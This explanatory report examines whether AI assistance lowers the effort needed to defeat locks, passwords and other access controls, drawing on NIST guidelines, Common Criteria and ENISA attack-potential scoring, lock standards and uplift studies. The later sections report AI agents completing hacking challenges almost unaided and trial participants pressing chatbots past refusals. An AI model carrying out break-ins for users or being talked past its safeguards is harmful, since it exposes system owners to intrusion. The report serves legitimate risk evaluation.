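# Does AI assistance make locks, logins and other access controls easier to defeat?

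## What does it take to defeat an access control?

An access control is any mechanism that lets authorised people in and keeps others out, such as a padlock on a shed or a bank's login page. Nearly all access controls can be defeated, but an intruder needs resources such as time, skill and tools, and may risk arrest. Security standards certify products based on assumptions about these requirements and risks. AI systems can now answer technical questions, write software and operate computers, so they may have made some of those assumptions out of date.

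### The main kinds of access control

The mechanical lock is the oldest of these controls. In an ordinary front door, the cuts on the key lift a row of small pins to the heights that let the cylinder turn. An electronic lock uses data instead of the shape of a key. For example, a hotel room lock reads a code from a guest's card, checks it and releases the bolt. Electronic locks have a physical part and a digital part, and either can fail.

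A password is a secret that the user knows. In *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), NIST, the American standards institute, sets the rules for logins to US government services. It requires passwords to have at least 15 characters when they are the only check, and at least eight when there is also a second factor. The second factor is usually proof that the user holds a particular device. A common example is the six-digit code that a phone app displays when someone logs in to a bank. The app and the bank share a secret, and each calculates the same short-lived code from it.

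A phone that unlocks when it recognizes its owner's face uses a biometric check. No two pictures of a face are identical, so the system scores how closely the new picture matches a stored one and accepts any score above a threshold. A higher threshold rejects more impostors but also more owners. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the technical chapter of the same guidelines, allows at most one false match in 10,000 when impostors present their own faces. For impostors who present a fake, it recommends a much looser limit of fewer than seven acceptances in 100.

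Lastly, some access controls rely on a cryptographic key, a long secret number that a device uses without revealing it. Many websites now offer passkeys, which work this way. The site sends a fresh random challenge, the device signs it with the key, and the site checks the signature. NIST's minimum strength for such keys is 112 bits, meaning the best known attack should need about 2<sup>112</sup> steps, a number with 34 digits. That is too many to carry out, so an attacker would look for a mistake in the software or a way to get hold of the device.

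### Why designers aim to raise effort

An access control has to let people in within seconds, even though they mistype things and lose their keys. So there is always a legitimate way in, which someone else might copy, guess or trick out of its owner. Making it harder to abuse also tends to make it harder for the owner to use. NIST, for instance, caps consecutive failed attempts at 100 for most logins. A cap of five would stop more guessers but also lock out more forgetful owners, and NIST describes its figure as a balance between the two. The designers accepted a small risk, which for a six-digit code is about a 1 in 10,000 chance that 100 guesses will include the right one.

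A cap on login attempts only helps against online guessing, in which an attacker tries passwords on a live login. In offline guessing, the attacker has stolen the site's password database and can test guesses on his own computers without limit. The main defence there is to store each password only as a hash, a scrambled version that is deliberately slow to compute, which slows each guess.

NIST tells sites to increase the computation each password hash requires as computers get faster. Hashed passwords are still more vulnerable to offline attack than to limited online guessing. NIST's *Authenticators and Verifiers*, written for the previous edition of the guidelines, notes that a password would have to be considerably longer to withstand offline attack than limited online guessing.

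In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* used the term "work factor" for the principle of comparing the effort needed to get round a mechanism with the resources of the likely attacker. They thought the principle suited physical security better than computers. This makes sense, since a single programming error can suddenly make a very difficult attack trivial.

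Certification builds on the same comparison. The Common Criteria (2022), an international rulebook for evaluating the security of IT products, sets a level of attacker that a product must resist. If an evaluator finds a flaw that only a stronger attacker could use, the evaluator records it as a "residual vulnerability" and the product can still pass. A certificate therefore covers attackers only up to the assumed level. If AI makes weak attackers stronger, they may be able to use flaws they couldn't use before, even though the product hasn't changed.

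### The parts of attacker effort

Attacker effort is the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, access and equipment that a successful attack requires, together with the risk of being caught. For a locked records room in an office, time includes preparation as well as the minutes at the door. Expertise is general skill, such as understanding how locks work. Knowledge of the target is specific to this room, such as what lock it has, who holds the keys and when the building empties. Access means getting to the door, though for a website a network connection may be enough. Equipment can be a hand tool, a laboratory instrument or a rack of computers.

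The first five follow the standards closely. Common Criteria evaluators record time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment. *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has much the same list. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) adds the "window of opportunity" as a separate factor. The Common Criteria list has no separate heading for the risk of being caught and covers it, if at all, under opportunity, though this risk may matter most for a burglar or an employee with a job to lose.

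These parts can stand in for one another to some extent. An expert needs less time than a beginner, and good equipment can make up for limited skill. But if the hard part of an attack is standing in a corridor in view of a camera, free expert advice does not help very much. AI therefore makes an access control easier to defeat only if it eases a part of the attack that was stopping people.

Attackers can also choose how to get in, so the effort they need depends on the easiest method available. NIST points out that phishing (tricking people into handing over their details) and recording keystrokes work as well on long, complex passwords as on simple ones. AI that made deception easier would therefore make accounts easier to break into, even if it were useless at guessing passwords.

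### Three kinds of AI help

AI can explain how to defeat an access control, write tools for doing it, or carry out the steps itself. These affect different parts of the effort, but people often call all three "help" without distinguishing them.

A chatbot explains when it answers questions and the person carries out every step. Explanation could plausibly reduce the expertise an attacker needs and the time a beginner spends working out what to read. It could also reduce how much an attacker needs to know about the target beforehand, if the facts are already public, for instance in a manual. The Common Criteria rulebook warns that readily available information "may substantially enhance the attack potential of a given attacker", where attack potential is the scheme's score for effort. Search engines had this effect long before chatbots, so a chatbot matters only for what it adds to them. An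 explanation does not get an attacker past a site's front gate, and it is a poor substitute for tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only with practice.

With tool-writing, the AI produces a working program that the person then runs. This replaces one kind of expertise, programming, and can replace equipment that is software. The need for programming skill used to be a real barrier. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) says that unskilled attackers could not exploit even known weaknesses unless a more skilled programmer had prepared the code for them. But a person who receives a program from a chatbot still has to run it and understand what went wrong when it fails.

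An AI agent also runs programs, reads the results and decides what to try next. It could reduce the expertise an attack requires much further than a chatbot can, because the person no longer has to work out how to get from one step to the next. It could also reduce the hours the person has to put in. In work by Sperisen and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, people who had chatbots from 2025 almost never finished the harder hacking exercises, whereas agents from 2026 finished all of them with little guidance.

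TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* summarizes the International AI Safety Report 2026, which also separates AI that assists from AI that executes. The report, which predates the RAND result, found that agents lost track of long attacks and failed to recover from simple errors. The two findings are about different things, since an exercise is shorter and tidier than a full operation, but AI is clearly moving fast from assisting with attacks to executing them.

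The effect of agents on the risk of being caught is much less clear. An agent might shorten an attack, leaving less time for anyone to notice it, but it might also make mistakes that set off alarms. Sperisen and colleagues note that exercises of this type have no active defenders to detect an attack and respond, so the results cannot settle the question.

None of the three gets a person to a locked door. This gives some reason to expect a larger effect on digital controls than on physical ones, because digital controls are often easy to reach and much of the remaining effort is skill and time. Testing that expectation requires a way to measure the effect.

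### Measuring the difference AI makes

The measure is uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with AI than the same kind of person achieves with the internet but no AI. A determined beginner without AI still has search engines, videos and forums, so crediting AI with everything its users achieve would include what they could have achieved with those alone.

Not everyone uses "uplift" this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects conflicting definitions, including OpenAI's occasional use of the word for one model version's improvement over another, with no people involved. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who run uplift studies and found that the comparison group varies too. Some studies allow that group basic internet search, while others give it access to human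 experts or other software. Two uplift figures may therefore have different baselines. Paskov and colleagues also call the term a misnomer, because some of these studies find no improvement.

Keeping AI away from the comparison group has become hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI safety tests, warns that search engines now have AI built in and that participants can use commercial chatbots after hours. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had their comparison group avoid Google's AI summaries. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, blocked chatbots on both the laptops and the network, but four of the 76 people in the comparison group still reported occasional AI use. If future comparison groups routinely search with AI, measured uplift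 will shrink even as everybody becomes more capable.

Uplift also comes in two forms that are easy to confuse. Suppose that 200 beginners try to get past two practice controls, one easier and one harder. Half have only the internet, and the other half also have an AI system. The numbers are invented.

| Practice control | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
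| Easier | 40 of 100 succeed | 60 of 100 succeed | 20 percentage points | 1.5 times |
| Harder | 1 of 100 succeeds | 4 of 100 succeed | 3 percentage points | 4 times |

AI raised the success rate by more percentage points on the easier control, but by a larger ratio on the harder one. With ten attackers at each control, AI would add two break-ins at the easier one and, on average, less than one at the harder one. The ratio still matters because people who install the harder control are counting on success being rare, and success was four times as common with AI. But the ratio is unreliable when few people succeed, and here it rests on a difference of three people, which could easily be luck.

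Trial results can be stated as a difference in percentage points or as a ratio. Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to work through biological procedures, and 68.8% of the AI group completed the cell culture task, against 55.3% of the internet group. That is a difference of 13.5 percentage points, or a ratio of about 1.25. Only four of 77 people with AI and five of 76 without it completed the core sequence of three tasks, a ratio of 0.79 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Based on those figures alone, AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a difference of 18 percentage points in how many novices completed the easiest hacking task, and a ratio of 2.2 for the speed of novices who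 completed a challenge. Those two figures can't be meaningfully compared, because one is a difference in completion rates and the other is a ratio of speeds.

A model's benchmark score is also different from the uplift it gives its users. Suppose the AI system in the invented example correctly answers 90 of 100 written questions about the harder control. The people who used it still succeeded only four times in 100, compared with once in 100 for those without it. They may not have known what to ask, or they may have been unable to carry out a correct answer. On another task, a model could score 90 and provide no uplift because everything it knew was already on the web.

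In Zhang and colleagues' study of computer-based biology problems, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but the models working alone often outperformed the novices using them. Hong and colleagues chose models with strong scores on relevant biology benchmarks for their laboratory trial, but the group with AI did not complete the core sequence more often than the group without it.

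Agents narrow this gap because the user has less to get wrong when the AI carries out the steps itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimates the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete on its own, measured by the time human experts need for them. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute estimated in February 2026 that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. Such an estimate is closer to what a person could achieve if they can hand the job to an agent. Measuring uplift still requires knowing how the same person would have done without the agent.

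## How do security standards measure attacker effort?

Security standards measure attacker effort in two main ways. Evaluators of smartcards and similar electronics give an attack points for the time, skill and equipment it needs, then add up the points. Laboratories that test doors and locks usually attack the product with a fixed set of tools and count the minutes until it gives way. A chatbot might supply some of the skill counted in a smartcard's score, but the times for doors and locks come from testers who already had the skill.

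### Scoring an attack on a smartcard

Common Criteria evaluators express effort as attack potential, a score that rises with the difficulty of the attack. ENISA publishes detailed scoring rules for smartcards, such as bank cards, as part of the EU's certification scheme, the EUCC. The current version, version 2, dates from February 2025. It became final with an amendment to the scheme in December 2025, according to ENISA's web page *EUCC Certification Scheme*.

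A laboratory spends about three person-months trying to break a new chip. For each attack that works, the evaluators estimate what a real attacker would need, which may be more time than the evaluators spent. The chip's maker can challenge the estimate, and the certification body settles any dispute. The score is therefore a judgement that the parties can dispute, even though it looks like a measurement.

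Time and expertise are two of the six factors. Another is knowledge of the product, which adds no points if public information is enough and up to nine if only a few of the maker's employees know what the attacker needs. The access score depends on how many cards the attacker must obtain, because some attacks destroy cards, and fewer than ten adds no points. The equipment rating depends mainly on purchase price. Equipment is "standard" up to €10,000, "specialised" from there to €200,000, and "bespoke" above that. The last factor covers special test cards that have some protections switched off or contain secrets the evaluator knows. These cards speed up the laboratory's work, and the points reflect how hard it would be for an attacker to get one.

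Leaving out the risk of being caught makes sense for a smartcard, since an attacker can buy or steal one and work on it at home.

The points for the three factors that AI seems most likely to affect are:

| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Under a day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under a week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under a month | 3 | 6 |
| | Over a month | 5 | 8 |
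| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Multiple expert | 7 | 6 |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |

Identification means working out the attack, and exploitation means repeating it on another card. During identification, replacing an expert with a proficient attacker lowers the score by three points, the same reduction as cutting the work from just under a month to under an hour.

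### Layman, proficient and expert

A layman has no particular expertise. A proficient attacker knows the basics of how the product's security works and can follow someone else's procedure if the instructions spell out any adjustments. Someone with enough practice to run off-the-shelf equipment from its manual also counts as proficient.

An expert has deep knowledge and can do things that no instructions cover, such as turning a newly published research paper into a working attack, adapting a known attack to a different product or inventing a new one. An attacker who can operate complex equipment that can't be learned from a manual alone also counts as an expert. "Multiple expert" is for attacks that need experts in clearly different fields, such as cryptography and the physical manipulation of chips.

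What separates an expert from a proficient person is roughly the ability to adapt instructions rather than just follow them. AI could blur this distinction. ENISA expects only experts to be able to read a paper and write working code for a new target, but a proficient person with an AI system that can do this may no longer need an expert.

But good instructions don't always lower the rating. If a procedure is public and complete but very complex, evaluators can still rate the attack as needing an expert. ENISA gives the example of a focused ion beam, a machine that can cut and rewire the circuits inside a chip. Even when the attack is simple and well described, using the machine takes an expert because a layman lacks the tacit knowledge.

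### Why devising and repeating an attack get separate scores

The general Common Criteria method gives an attack one set of points. Smartcard evaluators give it two, one for devising the attack and one for repeating it, because the people who rely on the certificates want to know how much effort an attack takes after someone has published it. Suppose one attack takes six months to devise and an hour to repeat, while another takes a week to devise and a further week for every card. A bank with millions of cards in circulation should worry more about the first, even though it was much harder to devise.

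ENISA assumes that whoever devises the attack in the identification phase writes a script of step-by-step instructions, including the equipment and any mathematics, and that a different attacker follows it in the exploitation phase. Exploitation therefore often needs less time and skill than identification. In the extreme case, the first attacker extracts a master key that all the cards share, and exploitation scores zero because the script can include the key.

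Time spent repeating an attack (exploitation) scores more points than the same time spent devising it (identification). Just under a week of work is worth two points in identification and four in exploitation, probably because the attacker has to spend that week again on each card, which limits how far the attack can spread.

Evaluators then add the two scores, since a complete attack needs both phases. The total alone doesn't show how the effort is split between them. An attack that scores 15 for identification and 6 for exploitation has the same total as one that scores 6 and 15, but the bank would much rather face the second. The evaluators record both scores in their report.

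The scheme also accounts for the spread of knowledge. When evaluators develop a new type of attack, the time and expertise that went into developing it count towards the score only until a date that the certification body sets. After that, the attack is part of the state of the art. A card's score can therefore fall even if the card hasn't changed, and this was true before anyone used AI to attack one.

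### A worked example

In a hypothetical attack, an expert with specialised equipment could devise the method in just under a month, and a proficient attacker with the same class of equipment could then repeat it in just under a week. The attack requires only public information, fewer than ten cards and no special test cards, so the other factors score zero. Suppose AI lowers the required expertise by one level and the time needed by one band in both phases.

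| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Identification** | | |
| Time | Under a month: 3 | Under a week: 2 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 3 |
| Subtotal | 11 | 7 |
| **Exploitation** | | |
| Time | Under a week: 4 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 2 | Layman: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| Subtotal | 10 | 7 |
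| **Total** | **21** | **14** |

ENISA converts totals into ratings. A total of 15 or less earns no rating. A total of 16 to 20 means the card resists attackers with "Basic" attack potential, 21 to 24 "Enhanced-Basic", 25 to 30 "Moderate", and 31 or more "High". If this is the easiest attack on the card, the card resists Enhanced-Basic attackers when they work without AI but earns no rating when they use it. The maker would then have to fix the weakness before the card could pass at even the lowest level.

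Of the seven points lost, five come from expertise and two from time. Equipment still accounts for seven of the remaining 14 points. An AI system can't replace a laboratory instrument, so a card whose attacks all need expensive instruments would lose a smaller share of its points.

In this example, losing a single point would have lowered the rating, because 21 is the lowest score in its band. The size of the reduction is an assumption. Trials with novices give some evidence about whether AI moves people up a level, but nobody has run them on smartcards with ENISA's definitions.

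Many smartcards must meet a higher requirement. The most demanding Common Criteria level requires resistance to High attackers, so every attack that works must score at least 31, and the example card would fail with or without AI. The same seven-point loss would lower an attack score of 31 to 24, taking the card from High past Moderate to Enhanced-Basic, while a card with a score of 38 would drop to 31 and keep its rating. The certificate gives only the band, so a buyer who sees "High" can't tell which of these cards they have.

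The scoring of time also has a cutoff. If an attack takes too long to be useful, evaluators call it "not practical" and the card automatically gets a High rating against it. ENISA gives the example of a card that has its own keys and that the bank deactivates within days of the owner reporting it lost. An attack that takes a week to extract those keys is not practical. If AI cut the week to a day, evaluators would have to score the attack, and the score might be low. A card that contains keys for the whole system may have no such cutoff, because even a year-long attack on it could be worthwhile.

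### Which points AI could remove

The AI column in the example probably overstates how much chatbots help. The scoring assumes that the first attacker has shared a full set of instructions, so a chatbot's explanation adds little in the exploitation phase. If AI lowers time and expertise only during identification, the subtotals are 7 and 10, for a total of 17, and the card keeps a Basic rating.

An AI agent might still lower the exploitation score by carrying out some of the steps in the script. In the example, the person repeating the attack has to be proficient even with instructions. If an agent could run the software and interpret the results, a layman might be able to repeat the attack, which would change the assumptions in a way that a clearer explanation would not.

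ENISA describes full sharing as a worst case and notes that rival criminal groups may keep their methods to themselves. A chatbot could then supply what another group had withheld. This would make attacks easier in practice without changing the official score, which is already based on full sharing.

AI that writes software could also remove points for equipment, because ENISA counts software as equipment. It rates a simple attack script as standard, but developing "more extensive attack scripts or programs" makes the equipment specialised. If the specialised equipment in the example were a program, and AI made it so easy to produce that it counted as standard, each phase would lose another two points and the total would fall from 14 to 10.

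That saving disappears if the attack also needs a specialised instrument. Evaluators normally score only the most demanding type of equipment, so if an attack needs a €50,000 oscilloscope, its equipment rating stays at specialised however cheap the software becomes. AI coding therefore matters most for attacks where software is the hardest thing to get.

Evaluators can count very sophisticated software either as bespoke equipment or as the time and expertise needed to write it. They must not count it again in the exploitation phase, because the second attacker can run the software already written. AI coding would reduce the score either way, but only in the identification phase.

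### The same attack under different rules

How much AI lowers a score also depends on the points table. ENISA has separate rules for what it calls hardware devices with security boxes, such as payment terminals. These rules use the same two phases, but in the identification phase an expert adds only two points instead of five, and a proficient attacker adds one instead of two. They also give points for each device the attacker needs, even if only one is needed.

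Under these tables, the hypothetical attack scores 24 points if it needs one fully working device in each phase and carries no risk of detection. The same assumptions about AI reduce the score to 20. Both scores fall in the Enhanced-Basic band, which runs from 16 to 24.5 here. The smartcard therefore loses its rating while the payment terminal keeps its own, even though attackers improve by the same amount. The results differ because two committees of specialists weighted skill differently, neither with chatbots in mind.

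The security-box rules account for the chance of being caught through a score for "window of opportunity". An attack that needs less than an hour with the device scores one point for identification and one for exploitation, while an attack that needs a week or more scores four and five. If AI shortens the work that has to happen at the device, it lowers the window-of-opportunity score as well as the score for time, but shortening only the preparation at home leaves the window score unchanged.

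When an attack has to run unattended for a long time, these rules also tell evaluators to divide that time by three, on the grounds that a computer can work 24 hours a day and a person eight. An AI agent could turn some of a person's working hours into unattended ones. It isn't clear that this discount should apply to those hours, because it was meant for delays that the attack itself imposes, such as waiting for glue to harden.

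### How lock and door standards count effort

Most physical security standards assign no points for an attacker's knowledge or expertise. *Classification concepts in Burglary Standardization* (2020), a white paper from the European Security Systems Association (ESSA), compares more than 50 burglary standards and sorts them by what they rely on. Some prescribe the construction, such as the thickness of a safe's walls. Others rely on a time the product must withstand attack, a set of tools, a number of blows from a machine, or a calculation of risk.

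The American standard for key locks, UL 437, sets how long a lock must resist attack, depending on the lock and the type of attack. The active edition is ULSE's *Key Locks* (2013). A door lock must resist picking (opening it without the key and without breaking it) for ten minutes, according to *UL 437*, an entry in the online lock encyclopedia Lockwiki.

EN 1627, the European standard for doors and windows, measures attacker effort by resistance time and the tools used. CEN's *Pedestrian doorsets, windows, curtain walling, grilles and shutters* (2021) has eight resistance classes, which correspond to methods burglars currently use. The lowest class, RC 1 N, requires no proof of resistance time, according to baukobox's *Basic knowledge*. A class RC 2 product is meant to resist simple tools such as screwdrivers for three minutes, according to *Resistance Classes According to DIN EN 1627-1630*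 (2022), a summary by the supplier Thermosash. *What is burglary resistance?*, by the supplier SITEC, describes the class RC 6 attacker as an experienced offender with powerful electric tools.

In Britain, BRE Global's *LPS 1175* (2020) gives each rating a letter for one of eight tool kits and a number for the minutes of resistance. A C5 door, for example, resists one attacker with tool kit C for five minutes. As a rough guide, A and B ratings suit homes and low-risk businesses, and G and H ratings suit extremely high-security sites. A buyer who needs ten minutes can also install two five-minute barriers, one behind the other.

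EN 1300 is the European standard for high-security safe locks. CEN's *Secure storage units* (2023) gives each tool a value and calculates "resistance units" from that value and the time the attack takes. This is the closest of the four to attack potential.

| Standard and edition | Products | Time | Tools and attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 437, 2013 | Key locks | Door locks: 10 minutes against picking, 5 against force. Security container locks: 30 minutes | Separate tests for each type of attack |
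| EN 1627, 2021 | Doors, windows, grilles and shutters | Depends on the class. RC 2: 3 minutes within a 15-minute test | More powerful tools in higher classes, up to an experienced offender in RC 6 |
| LPS 1175 Issue 8.1, 2020 | Doors, fences, cabinets and other barriers | 1, 3, 5, 10, 15 or 20 minutes | Eight tool kits. One attacker with kits A to E, two with F to H |
| EN 1300, 2023 | High-security locks for safes | Part of the calculation of resistance units | A value for each tool. Four classes, A to D |

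The minutes in an LPS 1175 rating leave out most of what a burglar does. The clock runs only while a tester is using a tool on the product, and it stops for rests and tool changes. The testers can study the drawings and try out methods beforehand, then use whichever method they expect to be quickest. In smartcard terms, the test measures the effort of exploitation but not of identification.

ESSA concludes that laboratories are usually several times faster than burglars because they test regularly, know the design and get several attempts. An AI explanation might therefore, at most, bring a burglar's knowledge closer to that of the testers, who still needed five minutes when working as fast as they could. That would bring the real delay closer to the shorter, rated one, but the rating would still be sound for the methods and tools used in the test.

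The assumption behind the choice of class may be weaker. A shop owner who buys an RC 2 door assumes that a burglar will use simple tools. If AI advice led more burglars to bring better ones, the door would still perform as certified, but the shop would need a higher class. There is little reason to expect a large effect, because burglars would still have to buy the tools, carry them and use them within earshot of the neighbours.

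EN 1300 is more exposed, at least for electronic locks. In the 2023 edition, CEN introduced separate values for two ways of using a personal computer against a lock: 0 basic units with standard software, and 25 with software written to manipulate that particular lock. The 25 units presumably reflect how hard such software is to obtain. If AI made it easy to write, the lock's rating would still count an obstacle that had largely disappeared. ENISA's treatment of attack software has the same weakness.

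### What the lock tests leave out

A rating in minutes applies only to the methods the laboratory tried. Marc Weber Tobias, a lock researcher who has demonstrated attacks on commercial locks for years, argues that this makes certificates misleading. He complained in *'Gross insecurity' of high-tech locks exposed* (Zetter, 2010) that the standards don't test for many techniques that work in practice. He wanted the packaging of certified locks to warn buyers that some techniques could open them in 30 seconds or less.

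Manufacturers disagreed. One told Zetter that it couldn't respond without seeing a video of the attack, and that its locks had passed "the most stringent lock-picking standard". That doesn't really answer Tobias's point that a lock can pass the picking test and still open quickly in some other way. Another manufacturer called the attack on its product unrealistic, which is a better objection. A technique that works for specialists on a workbench may be useless to a burglar, and a standard meant to cover every demonstration would never be finished.

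So far as standards bodies address this, they say that each standard covers a limited set of attacks and that buyers should check which. CEN states that EN 1627 does not directly cover picking. The companion test method, EN 1630, also excludes surreptitious attacks on electronic products, according to the catalogue of the Estonian standards body, EVS (2021). Under LPS 1175, resistance to manipulation of the lock cylinder is an optional extra, which BRE Global marks with a plus sign. *Cabinet Locks* (2019), from the American hardware manufacturers' association, BHMA, warns in its scope that the association tests under laboratory conditions and that results in actual use vary.

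Some standards go further. The association's standard for high-security cylinders (BHMA, 2002) includes tests for surreptitious entry as well as destructive tests and rules on controlling keys. It came out eight years before the article about Tobias, so standards writers were already addressing the problem. The standard helps only people who buy locks certified to it.

Tobias is right that a buyer could easily misread a grade as a promise about every kind of attack. The scope statements are accurate, but few people who buy a front-door lock will ever read them. Similarly, ESSA notes that a cylinder can pass an automated drilling test and still fail against a skilled burglar, who can react to the lock in ways a machine can't.

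The omissions matter more for electronic locks. EN 1627 sets no requirements for the access control system that controls when an electric lock opens. Under LPS 1175, testers examine the parts of a keypad or card reader that an intruder could reach with the permitted tools, and they try electrical manipulation only as far as those tools allow. BRE Global recommends separate testing and approval for the electronics. An office door could therefore have a good burglary rating even if nobody had evaluated the software that controls who gets in.

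AI advice could matter more for these untested methods than for the tested ones. If a laboratory took five minutes to force a door with the best method it could find, a well-informed burglar will probably need about five minutes too. A method outside the test has no such minimum, and the main obstacle may be that few people know about it. An explanation could remove that obstacle, unless the method also takes practice.

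## Does AI help novices break into computer systems?

In a 2025 RAND test, chatbots gave beginners modest help with practice break-ins, but almost never enough to complete the hard ones. By April 2026, an AI agent in a second RAND test could complete the hard ones almost by itself for less than $20. Both tests used the same challenges, so comparing them shows unusually directly how fast AI has reduced the skill needed to attack a computer system.

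### A trial of chatbots

The AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned the first test. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 people capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice hacking tasks on deliberately vulnerable systems. Players prove they got in by finding a hidden token, the "flag". Half of the participants, chosen at random, worked with AI chatbots, and the other half worked without AI. The models were among the best of 2025: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

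The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of steps that adds up to a complete break-in. They covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. RAND also compared novices with "technical" participants, a group that included people with some background in cybersecurity.

On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and five points higher among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the two harder chains in the eight hours they had, with or without AI. Most of the differences in completion rates were statistically insignificant, so chance could plausibly explain them.

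RAND describes this as limited evidence that novices gain more. If about half of the participants were novices, each group would have had about 39 of them, and an 18-point gap would amount to seven people. In groups that small, chance alone can produce a gap nearly that large. The comparison between the 18-point and five-point gaps is even less certain, because both numbers are uncertain.

The results for the harder chains don't rule out that the chatbots helped. If nobody finishes, the completion rate is zero whether people nearly got in or gave up after ten minutes. The laboratory biology trial had a similar problem, because only nine people completed its core tasks.

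RAND therefore also looked at the individual steps and found that novices gained most on the first questions in each chain, which it calls "onboarding" uplift. The chatbots seem to have given people some basic skills and the motivation to keep going, without making them much better at every later step. So chatbots made it easier to start an attack, but the expertise needed to finish a difficult one remained a barrier.

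Among people who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences were also not statistically significant, and they are hard to interpret because they include only people who finished. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, they were probably slow, and their times would make AI look less helpful than it was.

The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the help people could get from commercial chatbots with safeguards on, which may be less than the models could give.

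### The same challenges with an agent

In the follow-up, published in June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour. Using the models cost less than $20 in total.

The researchers gave the agent simple instructions that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. They intervened only a little, to deal with programs that had stopped responding. The agent did nearly all of the work that people in the trial had to do themselves.

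RAND used newer models than the trial did and an agent instead of chatbots, so we can't tell from its results how much each change contributed. Other tests suggest that both matter. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that better software around a model, such as tools for planning and running code, raised success on a programming benchmark by almost 40% in late 2024. Newer models also do far better than older ones when both work as agents.

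The follow-up had no control group and no novices. The RAND researchers who had designed the earlier study ran the agent themselves, and they may have been quicker than a beginner to notice a stuck program or a result that looked wrong. The result therefore shows what the agent could do with a little supervision, but not what share of beginners would succeed with it. RAND acknowledges that some people would find even installing Claude Code daunting, but adds that chatbots can help.

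The missing control group matters less here because the difference is too large for luck to plausibly explain. Almost nobody in the trial completed the harder chains, even with a chatbot and a full working day, but the agent completed all of them. If novices can install the agent and type a plain request, their uplift on these challenges would be close to the maximum possible. A better study would test that by giving novices an agent and recording how they do.

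RAND saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same target, so the times and costs include at least one run that had a head start. RAND thinks real attackers could benefit in the same way, because an organisation that only partly cleans up after a break-in may leave useful traces for the next intruder's agent.

### Beginners or experts?

RAND's hint that novices gain most seems to conflict with a much larger comparison. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions and training, analysed 1,078 teams in a three-day contest called NeuroGrid. Of these, 120 used AI agents and 958 had only human members. The teams attempted 36 challenges at four levels of difficulty.

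*Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that teams with AI completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks in the same time as teams without it overall, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams. Weaker teams sometimes solved more challenges with AI, but the lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams. They often got stuck in unproductive loops, which Hack The Box blamed on poor oversight and unfamiliarity with the tools.

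Those figures support the headline, since AI gave elite teams the largest gain in speed, but its advantage in solve rate was smaller among the best teams. Across all active participants, AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of human teams. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio was only 1.7, with AI teams solving 27% of challenges and human teams 16%. This could be because the best human teams can already solve many challenges in three days, so AI mostly saves them time.

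It is also hard to know how much of any difference AI caused. Teams were not randomly assigned to use agents, and those that set them up may have been keener or better prepared than the others, which would make AI look more useful than it was. Grouping teams by how well they did also distorts the comparison. A team that does badly despite having AI is almost by definition one that AI didn't help much, so AI will tend to look less useful among low-ranked teams than it would among teams that started with little skill.

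Even the weakest teams in a hacking contest probably know more than RAND's novices, whom AI helped most while they were still learning the basics. The tools also differed. A beginner can benefit from asking a chatbot what a term means, but supervising an agent requires knowing enough to notice when it is wasting time. The AI advantage in NeuroGrid peaked at 3.89 times for mid-level participants on medium-difficulty tasks, which fits the idea that some skill helped people use the agents.

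That requirement may be fading, since the agent in RAND's follow-up needed very little supervision on its challenges. Still, Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reported in August that the top human team solved more challenges in Hack The Box's benchmarks, although teams with AI were faster.

A smaller study, *Script Kiddie Uplift* by Che, Poveda and colleagues, gives some support to the idea that weaker attackers benefit most. It tested 38 novices on eight tasks that a "script kiddie", an unskilled attacker who relies on other people's code, might attempt. In some attempts the novices used code written by mid-2025 models, and in others they used only the internet. With AI-written code, they got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71), and they completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

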